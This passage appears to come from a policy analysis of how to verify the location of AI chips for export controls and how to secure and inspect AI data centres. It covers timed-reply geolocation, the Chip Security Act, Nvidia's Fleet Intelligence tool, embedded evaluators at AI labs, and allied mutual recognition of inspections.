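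A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Because the number is random, the operator can't prepare the reply in advance. The delay then sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a round trip between the server and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal covers the distance twice. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and both the chip and the network equipment add delay.

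An operator could beat the fibre limit with a radio link, since radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 kilometres a second. A cautious inspector would therefore use the larger distance:

| Round trip | Limit in fibre | Limit by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

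Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip replies in 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and the mainland is further, so the chip isn't in either place. But it could be in Singapore, across the strait in Malaysia, or in Jakarta. More servers would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them, but not to a single building.

The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, even assuming the signal travels only through fibre. A slow router could make an honest operator fail that test. Data residency checks have the same problem. A reply that reaches a server in Dublin in 10 milliseconds could have come from Ireland or Britain.

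An operator can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem further away, but making it seem closer would require a signal faster than light. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key into a device near the server. That would be difficult, though researchers have extracted attestation keys from processors.

It would be much easier to rent a chip to a banned customer than to move it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check doesn't show who is using the chip, so it has to be combined with identity checks.

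### Is it worth the cost?

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two assessments probably cover different things, since CSET wants physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and sending inspectors abroad costs much more than running a few servers.

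CSET compared timed replies with other methods, including inventory software and video inspections, and concluded that timed replies backed by physical inspections would work best. It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers haven't paid enough attention to its shortcomings.

CSET proposes letting companies try their own methods first, and BIS could then require the best ones. A single body would track where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changed hands several times. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That seems right, since a chip maker that finds smuggling may lose a customer.

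### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The main American bill on this subject, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 and would require location checks on advanced AI chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study further features, such as protection against tampering, and could make them compulsory within two years, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

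The bill isn't law, but in November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

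Nvidia's own product supports Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors GPUs and can report their location. It became generally available, free of charge, in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) to use it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions from Congress about export controls.

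The requirement should apply to Nscale's sites in Norway and Portugal, because Nscale is British. It doesn't apply to Amazon or Microsoft, and Nvidia's software wouldn't cover Amazon's Trainium chips anyway. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs so far, which is less than half the number at Colossus 1 alone.

Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, so the company under inspection would supply much of the evidence. This arrangement is weaker than CSET's proposal, in which an independent organisation would run the servers.

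### Privacy and security objections

Nvidia objects to any hidden access or "kill switch" that would let someone disable its chips remotely. Its Fleet Intelligence service has no kill switch, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*. An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could shut down thousands of machines in cloud data centres in several countries at once.

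Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it forbids such features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill "may not be construed as requiring" a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. The clause does not ban these mechanisms, so a company could still add one voluntarily. CSIS also lists throttling, which slows a chip down, among the features the government might later require. This is hard to reconcile with the clause, unless CSIS was describing a different version of the bill.

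Timed replies raise a weaker privacy objection than most kinds of tracking. They don't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But a central record of where every large group of AI chips is supposed to be would help anyone planning an attack. The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites show that data centres can be targets, so the organisation keeping the record would need strong security.

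Timed replies also require a network connection, and the most secure sites aren't supposed to have one. The bill therefore accepts periodic visits instead, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. For a commercial inference site that is already connected to the internet, answering an occasional message would add little risk.

### Could an outsider use attestation?

An auditor or regulator could receive the same attestation reports that a developer checks before releasing a model's decryption key. It could use them to check machines in another country without seeing the model's weights or customers' questions.

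An outsider would first need to know which software is acceptable. An auditor could review the developer's code, record its expected measurement and compare every later report with that measurement. The developer would have to submit each update for review, which could delay urgent fixes unless the auditor worked quickly.

Attestation reports don't show how many people can enter the building, and a company could leave some machines out of the attestation system. Attacks such as DDRop can also forge a report. An outsider should therefore combine attestation with visits to count the machines and look for tampering.

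### Do the embedded evaluators examine data centres?

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

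Neither arrangement appears to include a right to inspect data centres or cloud partners. All four organisations specialise in how models behave or work internally, not in guards, locks and server hardware. OpenAI could agree to a wider scope, but it would need a partner's consent to let an evaluator into the partner's building.

Employee-level access is limited at a rented site. If Claude runs in India the way Amazon has described for Bedrock, Anthropic's own engineers can't enter the accounts that hold the weights, and METR's staff presumably couldn't either. METR could still report whether Anthropic has checked Amazon's claims if it read Anthropic's contract with Amazon, reviews of Amazon's security and record of incidents.

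### The IAPS proposals

IAPS recommends four measures for Western governments and suggests which American agencies could carry them out.

| Proposal | Who would lead it in the United States |
|---|---|
| Write a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current best practice and later covering attacks by states | NIST, with defence, security and intelligence agencies |
| Pay for research on hardware that leaks fewer secrets, safer supply chains and ways to stop weight theft | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
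| Share reports of incidents and near misses between companies and governments | Department of Homeland Security |
| Find which important components come from China and buy them elsewhere | Commerce Department |

IAPS's summary gives no overall budget or deadline for the proposals. In it, IAPS asks for two new programme managers at DARPA but doesn't say how much money they should have. IAPS argues that governments need to act because companies don't bear the full cost of a breach and so spend too little on preventing one.

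NIST's draft is a start on the standard, but there has been less progress on components. Shah and Feldman report that the Commerce Department drafted restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres, then shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. Companies can replace suppliers without waiting for a rule, but many companies are competing for the same scarce parts.

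The standard is the most urgent of the four. IAPS notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a new building than to add later. The first part of Anthropic's Queensland campus is due to open in 2027, so a standard that takes another year or two would arrive after the design was fixed. Anthropic could reduce this risk by adding the likely requirements to its agreement with the landlord now, such as space for supervised access and separate management networks.

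### Could allies accept one another's inspections?

If every government insisted on inspecting every site that mattered to it, Amazon might face American, British and German inspectors in the same building in Ireland. Each inspection would cost money and give more people access to sensitive areas. Alternatively, one trusted government could inspect the site and share the results.

Governments already rely on one another's security and safety checks in other fields. The American drug regulator assessed the inspectors of each EU member state and, since 2019, has been able to rely on medicine factory inspections by all of them. About 30 countries also recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria agreement. But that recognition generally covers only the lower levels of testing, because governments prefer to check the products that protect their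 most sensitive secrets themselves.

AI data centres would probably follow the same pattern. Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States could agree on how to check locks, logs, staff screening and two-person approval, and accept one another's results for ordinary commercial inference. They would be less willing to accept one another's results for SL4, because an inspector may need classified information about how state hacking groups work, and governments share such information with few others.

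Allies would also have to agree on what counts as passing an inspection, which is another reason to finish a common standard. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies. If its members shared standards for incident reports, they could next share standards for inspections. BIS could then accept a British inspection instead of demanding its own. BIS's threats against countries that tolerate evasion may also produce cooperation, but a government that fears losing access to chips has a reason to hide a bad inspection result.

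Where the American government has no agreement with the host country, it can work through the data centre's operator instead. Richardson and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could keep records and check whether AI developers follow the rules. In their data, American companies account for all the investment with an identified operator in 26 countries, and Chinese companies do in 8. The American government could, for example, require Amazon to report on security in Mumbai without sending anyone to India, but Amazon would then be reporting on itself.

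Mutual recognition works worst when the host government is the suspected thief. An Emirati inspector could confirm that a site in Abu Dhabi has good locks and cameras, but a developer worried about Emirati intelligence would learn little from that. The developer would need inspectors from another country, with the right to bring their own equipment, choose which servers to open and take their findings home.
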